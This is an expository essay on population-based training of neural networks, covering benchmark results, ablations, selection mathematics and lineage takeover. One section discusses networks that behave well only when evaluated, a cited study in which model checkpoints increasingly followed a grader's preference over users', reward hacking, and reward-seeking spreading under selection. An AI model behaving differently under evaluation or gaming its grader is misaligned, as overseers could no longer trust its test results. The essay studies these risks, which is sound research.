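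With four workers, pairwise learning beat PBT by 24% on a simulated swimmer and by 32% on a two-legged walker. But PBT did unusually badly on the walker, where pairwise learning beat random search by only 5%. With eight workers, its lead over PBT was at most 7% on all six tasks. When Bai and Cheng cut the interval between copying rounds to a fifth, the four-worker lead disappeared on the swimmer and fell to 6% on the walker, but rose to 41% on a four-legged "ant". PB2 also did worse with the short interval, scoring 3,010 on the ant against random search's 4,283. Short intervals give noisier scores, and a model fitted to noisy scores can easily propose bad settings.

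All these gains come from papers that introduced the winning method. Chebykin and colleagues, who were also introducing a method, found that BG-PBT had the highest average of the five older methods in their comparison. In an earlier benchmark of theirs, no variant consistently beat the others. It seems fairly safe to conclude that random perturbation is a poor choice for four or eight workers if the starting ranges are wide, but it is much less clear which replacement is best.

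### The 2017 results against random search

The 2017 reinforcement learning experiments used larger populations and the simple random rules. PBT and random search trained the same number of workers for the same number of steps, and the experiments compared the best workers from each. Scores are percentages of human performance.

| Domain | Workers | Hyperparameters tuned | Random search | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
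| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels | 40 | learning rate, entropy cost, unroll length | 93% | 106% |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | learning rate, entropy cost, intrinsic reward cost | 147% | 181% |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | learning rate | 36% | 39% |

DeepMind Lab is a set of first-person 3D tasks, many of them mazes. The entropy cost controls how strongly training pushes the agent to keep its actions varied, and the unroll length is the number of time steps each update covers. The intrinsic reward cost is specific to the Atari agent, in which one part of the network sets goals for another and rewards it for reaching them.

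PBT did better than random search on 12 of the 15 DeepMind Lab levels, worse on two and the same on one. The headline averages are 93 for random search and 106 for PBT, but a plain average of the 15 figures in the appendix gives about 135 and 150. The headline figures presumably use some other average, though the gain is similar. On Atari, the largest improvement was in Ms. Pac-Man, from 6,506 points to 9,001, which was then the best result for an agent that saw only the screen. Jaderberg and colleagues chose the four games because this type of agent was known to do well on them, so the 34-point gain may not be typical of Atari games. With only 10 workers, PBT did no better than random search on two of the four.

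The StarCraft gain is small and uneven. PBT raised the score from 95 to 125 in a mini-game about fighting two kinds of enemy unit, but made no difference in one about collecting resources. PBT could tune only the learning rate there, which may have limited its effect.

### Schedules that nobody designed

Jaderberg and colleagues traced the hyperparameters of successful workers back through the run. On the DeepMind Lab level "horseshoe colour", the learning rate fell as training progressed, as in most hand-designed schedules. On a maze level where the agent has to remember the location of a goal, the unroll length gradually increased. Longer unrolls let an agent learn to use information from further back, and on this level it ended up well above human performance.

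The translation networks provide the best test of whether PBT finds good schedules, because researchers had already tuned the standard one extensively by hand and with Bayesian optimisation. It starts with a very low learning rate, raises it quickly and then lets it decay. PBT found a similar schedule, in which the rate began low, jumped by a factor of about a thousand and then fell roughly exponentially, with sharper changes than in the hand-made version. It also found a dropout schedule of a kind people rarely consider. Dropout rose almost tenfold, returned to its starting value and then slowly climbed to about ten times that value again. The test-set BLEU score rose from 22.30 to 22.65.

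For the image generators, PBT lowered both networks' learning rates, but the 2017 paper describes the schedules inconsistently. In one passage, the schedule for the discriminator, the network that judges the images, closely tracks the best hand-made one, while the generator's deviates. In another, the discriminator's rate falls much more steeply than usual and the generator's slightly less.

A falling learning rate is weak evidence that PBT has found a good schedule. Repeatedly multiplying it by 0.8 or 1.2 tends to lower it even without selection, and selection for quick gains lowers it further. The growing unroll length and the dropout curve are stronger evidence, since perturbation alone would have pushed both down.

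### Copying alone and adapting alone

PBT both copies weights and adapts hyperparameters, so its gains could come from either. Jaderberg and colleagues tested this on four DeepMind Lab levels with 20 workers. In the "hyperparameters only" version, a weak worker takes a stronger one's hyperparameters and alters them but continues with its own weights. In the "weights only" version, a weak worker copies a stronger one's weights, and every worker keeps its initial hyperparameters.

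| Level | No PBT | Hyperparameters only | Weights only | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Watermaze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe colour | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |
| Average | 57.5 | 43.4 | 55.3 | 68.4 |

Full PBT beat random search on all four levels, by 11 points on average. On three levels, adapting hyperparameters without copying weights did worse than doing neither. A likely reason is that random changes are often bad, and a worker that never copies weights can't replace the ones those changes damage. In full PBT, it would soon drop to the bottom of the ranking and copy better weights. Also, if the leader is ahead because of its weights, its hyperparameters may be no better than other workers'.

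Jaderberg and colleagues write that copying weights alone gives "some increase in performance", but in their table it helped on two levels, hurt on the other two, and slightly lowered the average score. Averaging percentage changes instead of scores does support the claim, giving a rise of about 5%, because the two gains came on the levels with the lowest scores.

"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" also reports results on its two-worker toy problem with copying alone and with hyperparameter changes alone. Copying produced most of the benefit. The paper says the real problems gave similar results, but the table doesn't show that. In the toy problem, the two workers have complementary settings, so passing the weights back and forth is enough to solve it. There is no reason to expect 20 randomly drawn learning rates to complement each other in this way.

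The table has one number per cell without error bars, and the numbers are noisy. On the horseshoe level, the best of 40 workers without PBT scored 75.4, lower than the best of 20, although the best of more random draws should on average be higher. Differences of a few points therefore mean little. The large drop for hyperparameters only and the consistent lead of full PBT are harder to attribute to chance, but four levels is a small sample.

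In another test on DeepMind Lab, Jaderberg and colleagues compared full PBT with training that used PBT's final hyperparameters from the start. Full PBT did better, and they concluded that its strength lies in adapting the hyperparameters during training, not just in finding good ones.

### Hyperparameter search or weight training?

Researchers disagree about what PBT is for. Li and colleagues treat random search as a special case of PBT, which places PBT among hyperparameter search methods, while *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) calls it "an optimisation method for the training of neural networks". According to Doulazmi and colleagues, sequential tuning looks for settings that can be reused in later runs, while population methods change the settings during a run to get the best possible single network from it.

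The strongest evidence for the weight-training view comes from Doulazmi and colleagues, who gave all 32 workers the same default hyperparameters for the whole run and let them copy only weights. These workers beat 32 independent runs on the simulated cheetah and the two-legged walker. When PBT also tuned the learning rate and entropy cost, performance on both tasks got worse. The gains from copying alone must come from luck, because reinforcement learning depends heavily on what an agent happens to discover, and copying passes one worker's lucky discovery on to the others. Doulazmi and colleagues conclude that a "non-negligible share" of the gains of population methods comes from this kind of luck rather than good tuning. Jaderberg and colleagues had noticed the same effect in 2017.

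Some evidence also supports the search view. PB2 and PBT copy weights in the same way, so PB2's large lead with four workers must come from how it chooses hyperparameters. Xu and colleagues found that their language models needed hyperparameter changes to get the full benefit. Chebykin and colleagues could reuse PBT's schedules on new networks in image classification, so the schedules have value apart from the networks they came from. The schedules could not be reused this way in reinforcement learning, and Chebykin and colleagues suggest treating PBT as weight training in such unstable settings.

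This reading of the evidence seems right to me, and it affects how to judge the compute PBT uses. If a run with 20 workers yields a schedule that others can reuse, its compute is spread over every later network trained with that schedule. If it yields only one good network, that network took 20 times as much compute as an ordinary one, and the fair comparison is with whatever else the same compute could have produced, such as the best of 20 independent runs or a single much longer one.

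## How copying the better network differs from gradient descent

Whether PBT is hyperparameter search or weight training depends partly on what copying does to the weights. Gradient descent and copying both change them, but they use very different information to do it. A single step of gradient descent is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ, h)

where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient, a list with one slope of the loss for each weight. A network with a million weights therefore gets a million separate corrections at every step, but the slopes describe only the immediate surroundings of the current weights.

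When a worker copies another network, the only information it uses is that the other network scored higher. The score doesn't show which of the million weights made the difference. The worker replaces all its weights with the other network's, however different they are. If the better network is good at finding the goal of a maze but bad at avoiding walls, the copy is too. Copying never produces a set of weights that no worker had before, so new weights come only from gradient descent.

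### How much information copying uses

Choosing one of N workers conveys at most log₂ N bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify it, so choosing one of 32 conveys at most 5 bits. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 32 translation networks for 400,000 steps with a possible copying round every 2,000 steps, so the final network's ancestry is one path through about 200 choices. Through copying, the BLEU scores can therefore have contributed at most about 1,000 bits (125 bytes) to that network. Each of the 400,000 gradient steps in the same run adjusted every weight.

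Even the 1,000 bits are an upper bound. Under truncation selection at 20%, a weak worker copies a random member of the top fifth, so the scores only narrow the choice by a factor of five, which provides 2.3 bits. The random draw supplies the remaining bits that determine which worker is copied.

A few hundred bits is a lot of information for deciding whether to raise or lower the learning rate, but far too little for setting a million weights, and PBT doesn't use it for that.

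Evolution strategies do try to set the weights from scores alone. In their common form, the algorithm makes n copies of one network, adds random noise εᵢ to the weights of each, and measures each copy's score Fᵢ. It then moves the original network towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt:

θ ← θ + (α / nσ) Σ (Fᵢ − F̄) εᵢ

Here α is the step size, σ the size of the noise and F̄ the average score. This approximates a gradient without differentiating the score, so it works on scores like "soups served". But 100 noisy copies of a million-weight network test only 100 directions out of a million, so the estimate is crude unless the number of copies is very large. Jaderberg and colleagues describe evolution strategies that also adapt their own settings as perhaps the closest relative of PBT. They say the difference is that PBT trains the weights by gradient descent instead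 of evolving them.

### The two-worker problem, step by step

The toy problem from 2017 shows what copying can add when the gradients are misleading. The true score is 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), but worker A's stand-in for it contains only θ₀ and worker B's contains only θ₁. Both workers start at (0.9, 0.9).

With a learning rate of 0.05, each step multiplies the weight a worker is training by 0.9 and leaves its other weight unchanged. After four steps, A is at (0.59, 0.90) and B is at (0.90, 0.59), so their true scores are equal. To isolate the effect of copying, the workers copy only weights and keep their own stand-ins. A coin toss breaks the tie, and B copies A. B is now at (0.59, 0.90) but still trains θ₁, so four steps later it reaches (0.59, 0.59). A, still training only θ₀, is at (0.39, 0.90). B now has the better score, so A copies B, and the process repeats.

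| Gradient steps | Best true score without copying | Best true score with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Limit | 0.39 | 1.20 |

Neither worker computes the slope of the true score. Each worker's gradient reduces one weight, and copying lets a single lineage benefit from both in turn. If both workers trained θ₀, the true score would stall at 0.39 however often they copied each other.

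### Separating the two effects

Evolutionary biologists have an equation for splitting a population's change into a part due to selection and a part due to everything that happens to individuals and their offspring. George Price published it in 1970:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E[w Δz] / w̄

In PBT, z is a trait of a network, such as its score, and w is the number of workers that hold its weights after the copying round. A bar marks an average over the population. The first term, *selection*, is positive when networks with more of the trait leave more copies. The second, *transmission*, is the average change in the trait between a network and its copies, counting each network once per copy.

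In an example with four workers scoring 50, 60, 70 and 80, the worst copies the best, and then every worker gains 3 points by training.

| Worker | Score before | Copies left (w) | Score after copying | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 80 | 83 |
| B | 60 | 1 | 60 | 63 |
| C | 70 | 1 | 70 | 73 |
| D | 80 | 2 | 80 | 83 |
| Average | 65 | 1 | 72.5 | 75.5 |

The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z, which is (0 + 60 + 70 + 160)/4 − 1 × 65 = 7.5. Adding the transmission term of 3 gives 10.5, the full rise from 65 to 75.5.

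Copying accounts for most of the rise in the average score, 7.5 points, but it left the best score at 80. Training then raised the best score to 83. PBT returns only the single best network, so the higher average helps only because two workers, instead of one, now train from 80.

Copying decides where the next gradient steps start, and it raises the best score only if those steps can improve identical copies by different amounts. They usually can, because the copies see different data and one of them has altered hyperparameters. Suppose the gain from training is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 6, instead of always 3. One worker starting from 80 reaches 83 on average. If a second worker copies that network and also trains from 80, the better of the two reaches 84 on average, because the larger of two such gains averages 4. If the second worker had stayed at 50, it would have reached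 at most 56 and could not have raised the best score.

The trait z can be anything measurable. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) gives eye colour and mating behaviour as examples, and cites uses of the equation that range from the evolution of cooperation to the breeding of music loops. Suppose the four workers play Overcooked and block their partner's path in 5%, 10%, 5% and 20% of episodes. When A copies D, the average rises from 10% to 13.75%, although nobody selected for blocking and it may have nothing to do with D's high score.

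The Price equation holds for any population, which limits its use. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) calls it an accounting correspondence, not a law that determines how copies and traits will change. The equation can divide a past change into parts, but to predict a change, a theory has to specify how training moves the weights and how scores determine copying.

### A theory of training and copying together

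Borghi and colleagues supply such a theory. They describe the population by a density f(θ, h), which gives the proportion of workers near each combination of weights and hyperparameters. It changes according to

∂f/∂t = T[f] + E[f]

The *training operator* T moves the density of workers downhill on the loss. It also spreads the density out, because small random batches make gradient steps noisy. The *selection–mutation operator* E multiplies the density at each point by exp(fitness), rescales it to keep the total constant, blurs it slightly along h to represent random hyperparameter changes, and subtracts the workers that were overwritten.

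Borghi and colleagues prove that a population running their version of PBT follows this equation more closely as it grows and as copying events spread out evenly in time, with randomness disappearing in the limit. In their simulations of a simple problem, the distribution of hyperparameters was visibly smoother with 100,000 workers than with 1,000. Real PBT populations usually have a few dozen, so chance has a large effect on them that the equation leaves out.

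The next simplification is to let gradient training run much faster than copying. The weights then have time to settle into an equilibrium that depends only on the worker's hyperparameters. If the training noise is equally strong in all directions, the probability of finding a worker at weights θ is proportional to exp(−βL(θ, h)), where a larger β means less noise. The weights drop out of the equation, and each h has a single *effective fitness*, which averages over all the networks that training under h might produce:

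F̄(h) = log ∫ exp(F(θ, h)) μ(θ | h) dθ

μ is the equilibrium distribution. If selection is also weak and mutations are small, the proportion ρ(h) of workers with hyperparameters h changes as

∂ρ/∂t = ρ (F̄(h) − ⟨F̄⟩) + (σ²/2) Δρ

Here ⟨F̄⟩ is the population's average effective fitness and σ is the size of the mutations. The first term is *replicator dynamics*, the standard model of selection in evolutionary game theory, in which whatever does better than average gains share at a rate proportional to its lead. The second term represents mutation and spreads the population out by diffusion.

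Borghi and colleagues prove, for the version before this last step, that the population's average hyperparameters approach the best ones, h*. Their bound on the squared distance shrinks as e⁻ᵗ down to a small tolerance. One unit of t is the time in which each worker makes one copy on average, so after three units the bound is about 5% of its initial value. The guarantee requires that there is a single best h*, that the starting range includes it, and that the selection pressure, a factor multiplying the fitness, is high enough.

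The last condition is harmless in an infinite population, which never runs out of variety, but in a population of 32, selection that strong would soon fill every machine with copies of one network. The proof also doesn't cover truncation selection, the rule most people use. Borghi and colleagues expect the same simplification to work for truncation selection but leave the rigorous analysis for later. They used this rule to train 500 small networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, and after 30 copying rounds the successful hyperparameters had clustered in one region.

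I think the assumption that the weights reach equilibrium between copying rounds is a bigger problem. If they do, it makes no difference whose weights a worker copied, because training under the same h leads back to the same distribution. The reduced equation therefore describes PBT only as hyperparameter search, and it can't explain why copying helped when Doulazmi and colleagues gave all their workers identical hyperparameters. It also gives each h a fitness that never changes, so it has a best setting but no best schedule. The full equation, which keeps the weights, has neither limitation, but the convergence guarantee doesn't apply to it.

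Simulations of the full process show training and copying working against each other. In one, a hyperparameter sets how far the minimum of the loss is from the true optimum. A hundred workers train for 50 steps between copying rounds. At each round, the median fitness jumps because workers copy networks near the true optimum. It then falls until the next round because mutating the hyperparameters has moved the minima of the workers' losses, and gradient descent takes the workers toward them. In the Price equation, the selection term is positive and the transmission term is negative, although every worker's loss is falling the whole time.

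A second simulation uses a landscape with four equally good solutions in separate valleys. Gradient descent takes each worker to the bottom of a nearby valley, and copying can move a worker to a different valley. The population ended up around only one of the four solutions.

### What copying can favour that the loss does not measure

Since fitness and loss are different quantities, copying can spread traits that gradient descent doesn't optimize for, such as stability. The gradient at a given step contains no information about whether training will collapse a thousand steps later. Generative adversarial networks often do collapse, with the generator diverging or producing only one kind of image. Under PBT, a worker that collapses gets a bad score and copies one that hasn't. Over many rounds, this should favour weights and hyperparameters that remain stable under further training. Jaderberg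 and colleagues report that PBT made the training of these networks stable, though they don't separate the effect of removing collapsed workers from the effect of better learning rates.

A worker can also get ahead through lucky exploration. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the agent has tried. In a large maze, a worker that never reaches the goal gets no reward to learn from, and a better learning rate won't change that. The forum post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that exploration determines which behaviours are ever evaluated for reward. Copying can pass one worker's discovery on to the rest, as it probably did in Doulazmi and colleagues' runs with identical hyperparameters.

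More worryingly, a network might learn behaviour that appears only under evaluation. If it can distinguish the episodes that determine its fitness from the ones it trains on, copying favours whatever it does in the fitness episodes. Language models can plausibly develop this kind of sensitivity. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers took four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, and taught each that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later checkpoints acted more in line with the grader's preference. Gradient updates produced that change, but a copying step that uses the same kind of grader would add to the pressure to follow the grader.

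How much selection could favor networks that behave well only under evaluation depends on how often it happens. Suppose one training run in a thousand yields such a network. If a developer trains 32 networks separately and picks the one with the best evaluation, the chance of ending up with such a network is at most 32 in a thousand, and it is that high only if such a network always wins. This is the 5-bit limit, since 5 bits can make something at most 32 times as likely. Training directly on the evaluation has no comparable limit, because every gradient step pushes towards passing it. PBT is closer to training directly on the evaluation, because it repeats the choice every round and continues training the winners. Two rounds of up to 32-fold amplification could be enough to offset the initial one-in-a-thousand chance.

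*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models the same kind of choice among training recipes instead of networks. Developers keep the recipes whose models evaluate well, so recipes behave like a population under selection. One of their traits is how strongly they train a model on a chosen family of tasks. If that family fits the evaluation badly, stronger training on it need not be an improvement. It may lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets high rewards by exploiting flaws in how they are calculated, or improve a proxy while making the model worse at its real job. The analysis reduces each recipe to a single trait, which is surely too simple for real recipes, but it treats selection as acting on the evaluation score, regardless of what the gradient updates optimized.

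### Reinforcement learning as selection among outputs

The contrast between gradients and selection is much weaker in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can raise a game score or a BLEU score, though neither is differentiable, because it uses the gradient of the output probabilities to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Other outputs become less likely as a result, much as better workers replace worse ones in the population.

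In simple cases the match is exact. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) considers an infinite population in which each individual sticks to one option. Individuals meet at random, and each switches to the other's option with a probability equal to the reward that option pays. The share πₐ choosing option a then changes at the rate

πₐ (qₐ − v)

where qₐ is the option's average reward and v is the average across the population. This is replicator dynamics again. Now replace the population with one agent that chooses a with probability πₐ. Whenever it gets a reward r between 0 and 1, it moves a small fraction of all its probability, proportional to r, onto the option it just chose. On average, its probabilities follow the same equation. If an option pays 1 and has a 20% share, and the alternative pays 0.5, then v is 0.6 and the share grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.4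 = 0.08, whether it is 20% of a crowd or 20% of one agent's choices.

Börgers and Sarin proved a version of this in 1997. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) also lists a correspondence between the form with mutation and a softmax update with an entropy term (softmax turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities). That term is the entropy cost that PBT tunes in game-playing agents. So inside one network, the entropy cost keeps some variety for selection to work on, roughly as random changes to hyperparameters do in a population. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* limits the correspondence to some softmax policy-gradient methods and excludes independent Q-learning, in which agents separately learn the value of each action.

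Replicator dynamics also explains why a lucky worker is worth copying. An option grows in proportion to the share it already has, which the forum post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls rich-get-richer. If a good option starts with a share p and its reward exceeds the alternative's by s, it takes ln((1 − p)/p)/s to reach one half. That is 2.2/s from 10% and 6.9/s from 0.1%. A worker at 0.1% that copies a network at 10% therefore cuts the remaining time by about two-thirds.

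The Price equation also applies to a single network. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a language model's possible answers as the population. Instead of the number of copies, w is the ratio of an answer's probability after a training step to its probability before. If an answer's trait doesn't depend on which version of the model produced it, transmission is zero and the whole change in the average trait comes from selection. In the four-worker example, the 3 points that each worker gained by training count as transmission in the population of networks. If those gains came from reinforcement learning, they were themselves the result of selection among each worker's outputs.

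Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt suggested an answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestion was right at least half the time during training, the model later followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When it was right 10% or 25% of the time, the model showed almost no such tendency. They present this as *trait hitchhiking*, the spread of a trait that the reward doesn't target. The example is slightly odd, because with four options a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, so following it did earn reward. They also tracked 15 internal features of another model, and the changes estimated from the Price equation correlated with the observed ones at 0.98. This is reassuring about the sampling, but the equation is true by definition, so the correlation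 doesn't test any claim about how models learn. They say that the equation accounts for changes between checkpoints and doesn't forecast them.

Forecasts need assumptions about which traits training favours. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One of its predictions is that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning can dominate after training even if it starts out very rare, as long as the tasks are diverse enough. The intuition is that a habit of working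 out what the scorer rewards gets reinforced in every game, while a trick for one game gets reinforced only in that game.

Gradient descent updates one network and doesn't need a population. Population-based training (PBT) adds a second round of selection by copying better networks. Reinforcement learning strengthens an unrewarded trait if, over thousands of samples, the trait tends to appear in high-scoring outputs. Copying duplicates everything about the better network, including behaviour that never came up in its training or evaluation. A trait can therefore spread because one good network happened to have it, and such coincidences are common with four workers or even forty.

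## Why one starting network takes over the population

Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their 2017 populations, one of image generators and one of Atari agents. Each tree starts from the initial networks and branches wherever one worker copied another. In each tree, every final worker descends from a single initial network, although several large branches survived for much of the run before dying out. In the image-generator tree, almost every copy went on to outscore its parent. In the Atari tree, some copies fell far below their parents even late in training.

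Workers belong to the same lineage if they descend from the same initial network. When a worker copies one from another lineage, it joins that lineage. Gradient steps change the weights and the explore step changes the hyperparameters, but neither changes a worker's lineage. A lineage disappears permanently when its last member copies a worker from another lineage, so the number of lineages can never rise. With enough rounds of copying, only one lineage remains, and its initial network has taken over the population.

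*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies population genetics to this kind of one-way loss in AI models that developers retrain on other models' output or combine by averaging weights. A model retrained on a single parent resembles an organism that reproduces asexually. If every member of such a population loses a capability, no copy remains from which to rebuild it. Gilestro compares this to Muller's ratchet, the irreversible buildup of damage in asexual populations. The paper isn't about PBT, but a PBT worker also inherits all its weights from one parent.

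### How long takeover takes

With 20 workers and truncation selection at 20%, the four worst workers in each round copy random members of the four best. Suppose the best worker belongs to a lineage whose members always outrank everyone else. In the first round, each of the four copying workers has a one-in-four chance of picking that worker, so on average the lineage grows from one member to two. Those two hold half of the top four places, so the next round adds two more on average. The lineage now fills the top four, and all four copying workers join it in every later round. In this average case, its size goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, so it takes over in about six rounds.

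Takeover also happens when no worker is better than another. If scores differ only by luck, the best four and worst four workers in each round are random, and lineages die out by chance one after another, a process called drift.

To find how fast one network takes over, we calculate the chance that two randomly chosen workers have weights from the same network after a round. Twenty workers form 190 pairs. Four of these pairs consist of a copying worker and the worker it copied. The four copying workers also form six pairs among themselves, and the two workers in such a pair choose the same source one time in four, which adds 1.5 pairs on average. The chance is therefore 5.5/190, or about 2.9% per round.

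The ancestries of two workers, traced back in time, meet after 380/11 rounds on average, or about 35. Finding one common ancestor for all 20 workers takes 2(1 − 1/20) = 1.9 times as long, or roughly 66 rounds. The factor of 1.9 comes from Kingman's coalescent, a standard approximation in genetics that lets only one pair of ancestries meet at a time. In this example several can meet in one round, so the approximation is rough while many ancestries remain. It works well once only two or three remain, and that stage takes up about 46 of the 66 rounds. The total varies a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 37 rounds.

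The same calculation for other population sizes gives these average numbers of rounds until takeover:

| Workers | One lineage always on top (truncation) | No real differences (truncation) | No real differences (binary tournament) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 32 | 16 |
| 20 | 6 | 66 | 36 |
| 40 | 7 | 132 | 76 |
| 80 | 8 | 266 | 156 |

Drift is faster under the tournament because half of the workers copy another in each round, compared with a fifth under truncation. Going from 20 workers to 80 adds 200 rounds to the time one lineage needs to take over by drift, but only two rounds to the time needed by a lineage that stays on top. A larger population therefore protects lineages from bad luck much better than from a rival with a steady lead, even if that lead would have disappeared later in training.

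The image-generator population had 45 workers and time for about 200 copying rounds. Drift alone would give a population of that size a common ancestor in about 150 rounds, so the single founder in its family tree is weak evidence that this founder was better than the other 44 starting networks.

The workers still differ after a takeover, just as living people differ even though they all descend from one woman in the female line. How much two workers differ depends on how recently their ancestries split. Under drift alone, a random pair of the 20 workers has trained separately for 35 rounds on average, but after a six-round takeover, any pair has trained separately for at most six.

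### What disappears and what spreads

The explore step may produce a lost hyperparameter setting again, but it can't recover lost weights, which came from a particular starting point and history of training data. A network restarted from random weights late in the run would score so badly that it would copy another worker at the next round.

When a network's weights are lost, a whole way of behaving can be lost too. According to Doulazmi and colleagues, a simulated humanoid can get stuck running on one leg. This earns a fair reward, and any change away from it lowers the reward so much that training rarely finds something better. If the lineage that takes over runs on one leg, a slower lineage that had begun to use both is no longer there to copy.

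The best evidence that this harms training comes from runs in which Doulazmi and colleagues gave every network the same fixed hyperparameters. Copying weights improved results on two tasks, but it could also make the population perform worse than 32 independent runs, which they attribute to a collapse in diversity.

Traits that don't affect fitness spread along with the ones that raise it. Suppose that 3 of 20 initial networks develop a habit that has no effect on fitness, and that training neither adds nor removes it. If the networks train independently, 3 of the 20 final networks have the habit, and the best one has it with a probability of 15%. Under PBT, the founder that takes over also has a 15% chance of being one of the three, so there is a 15% chance that all 20 final networks have the habit and an 85% chance that none do. PBT doesn't make the habit more likely in the best final network,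 but it removes the alternatives. If the habit turns out to be a problem, a developer who trained the networks independently can use the best one without it, but after a takeover there may be no such network.

A harmful trait can spread too, if the rest of the network makes up for it. Say lineage A scores 80 despite a habit that lowers its score by 5 points, and lineage B scores 77 without the habit. A network with A's strengths and without the habit would score 85, but copying can only pass on A's weights whole. When B's workers copy those weights, the population loses its only examples of the better behaviour. Gradient descent would then have to remove the habit from A.

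### Population size in practice

Jaderberg and colleagues tested PBT with populations of 10 to 80 on four Atari games. Each cell below gives the best worker's final score under random search, then under PBT, averaged over three runs.

| Game | 10 workers | 20 workers | 40 workers | 80 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 1,742 / 1,511 | 1,645 / 2,454 | 1,947 / 2,752 | 2,055 / 3,018 |
| Gravitar | 3,970 / 4,110 | 3,884 / 4,202 | 4,018 / 4,481 | 4,279 / 5,386 |
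| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,635 / 5,509 | 5,280 / 5,714 | 6,177 / 8,124 | 6,506 / 9,001 |
| Enduro | 1,838 / 1,958 | 1,881 / 2,213 | 2,079 / 2,228 | 2,166 / 2,292 |

With 10 workers, PBT did worse than random search on Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man. Both gaps are within the spread between runs, which was ±400 points for PBT on Amidar, so they are better evidence that PBT lost its advantage than that copying did damage. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the poor results to PBT's greediness, saying that a population too small to stay varied gets stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. They found that 20 to 40 workers were enough for strong and consistent gains, with smaller returns beyond that.

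PBT gains more from a larger population than random search does. Going from 10 to 80 workers raised random search's Amidar score by 18% and doubled PBT's. In Ms. Pac-Man, the gains were 15% and 63%. Both methods benefit from having more initial networks and hyperparameter settings, one of which may be very good, so PBT's extra gain comes from copying working better in a larger group. A plausible explanation is that larger populations lose variety more slowly, though they also produce more lucky discoveries to pass on.

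Larger populations use more compute, with 80 workers using eight times as much as 10. On Amidar and Enduro, PBT with 20 workers beat random search with 80, but on the other two games it did not. Doulazmi and colleagues saw a similar limit on simulated robots, where moving from 16 workers to 32 helped significantly and further increases helped less.

### Slowing the spread

Postponing copying does little harm. *IMPALA* (2018), which introduced a system for training reinforcement learning agents across many machines, allowed no copying for the first 20 million frames, because very rapid early adaptation reduces diversity. After that, a worker copied another, chosen at random, only if the other's score, as a percentage of human performance, was more than five points higher. Like the minimum gaps in other PBT systems, this rule slows drift.

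In *IMPALA*, workers also altered their hyperparameters when they had not copied anyone. This further increased diversity, but only in the hyperparameters. The number of surviving lineages depends on copying, regardless of the learning rates.

Splitting a population into islands, where networks compete only within their own group, can preserve more lineages. Chen (2019), in *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars*, describes how DeepMind and the car company Waymo used such groups, which they called "niches", when training a network with PBT to draw boxes around pedestrians and cyclists. The resulting networks produced 24% fewer false alarms than a hand-tuned one while finding over 99% of pedestrians, but Chen doesn't report how much the niches contributed.

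Complete isolation guarantees that one lineage survives on each island. But each island has fewer workers, so it loses variety sooner. In an island of eight where the two worst copy the two best, a lineage that stays on top takes over in four rounds, and drift alone takes only about 20 rounds. Isolation also wastes compute, because an island with poor networks keeps training them and can't copy a better solution found elsewhere. Doulazmi and colleagues found that four isolated groups of eight did worse than four groups that exchanged networks. In their method, workers ranked in the third quarter of their group can copy better networks from other groups, and the groups copy at different intervals.

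The amount of exchange needs care. Gilestro's model says how much diversity a small stream of newcomers preserves. The model concerns a network that trains partly on samples of its parent's output and partly on m samples of real data. The diversity of what it has learned settles at about

2m/(2m + 1)

of the diversity in the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two-thirds of it and ten preserve 95%, however large the rest of the training set is. Conservation biologists use the same arithmetic in their rule of thumb of one migrant per generation. If it roughly holds for islands of PBT workers, a migrant or two per round is already enough to mix the islands heavily, whether they contain 8 workers or 80. Migration would have to be rare to keep them distinct.

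Chen also mentions fitness sharing, which gives unusual networks an advantage. In the textbook version, each worker's fitness is divided by the number of workers similar to it, counting itself. Three near-identical workers that score 90 then count as 30 each, while a lone worker that scores 60 keeps its 60 and ranks above them. This protects rare solutions, but a worker at 90 may then copy one at 60. Fitness sharing also requires a measure of similarity, and a poor one would reward differences that don't matter.

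### Rewarding diversity directly

Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, built diversity into what the agents learn to maximise. They describe each agent by the actions it takes in a sample of situations, such as 20 randomly chosen states of the game. The similarity of two agents is then

k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

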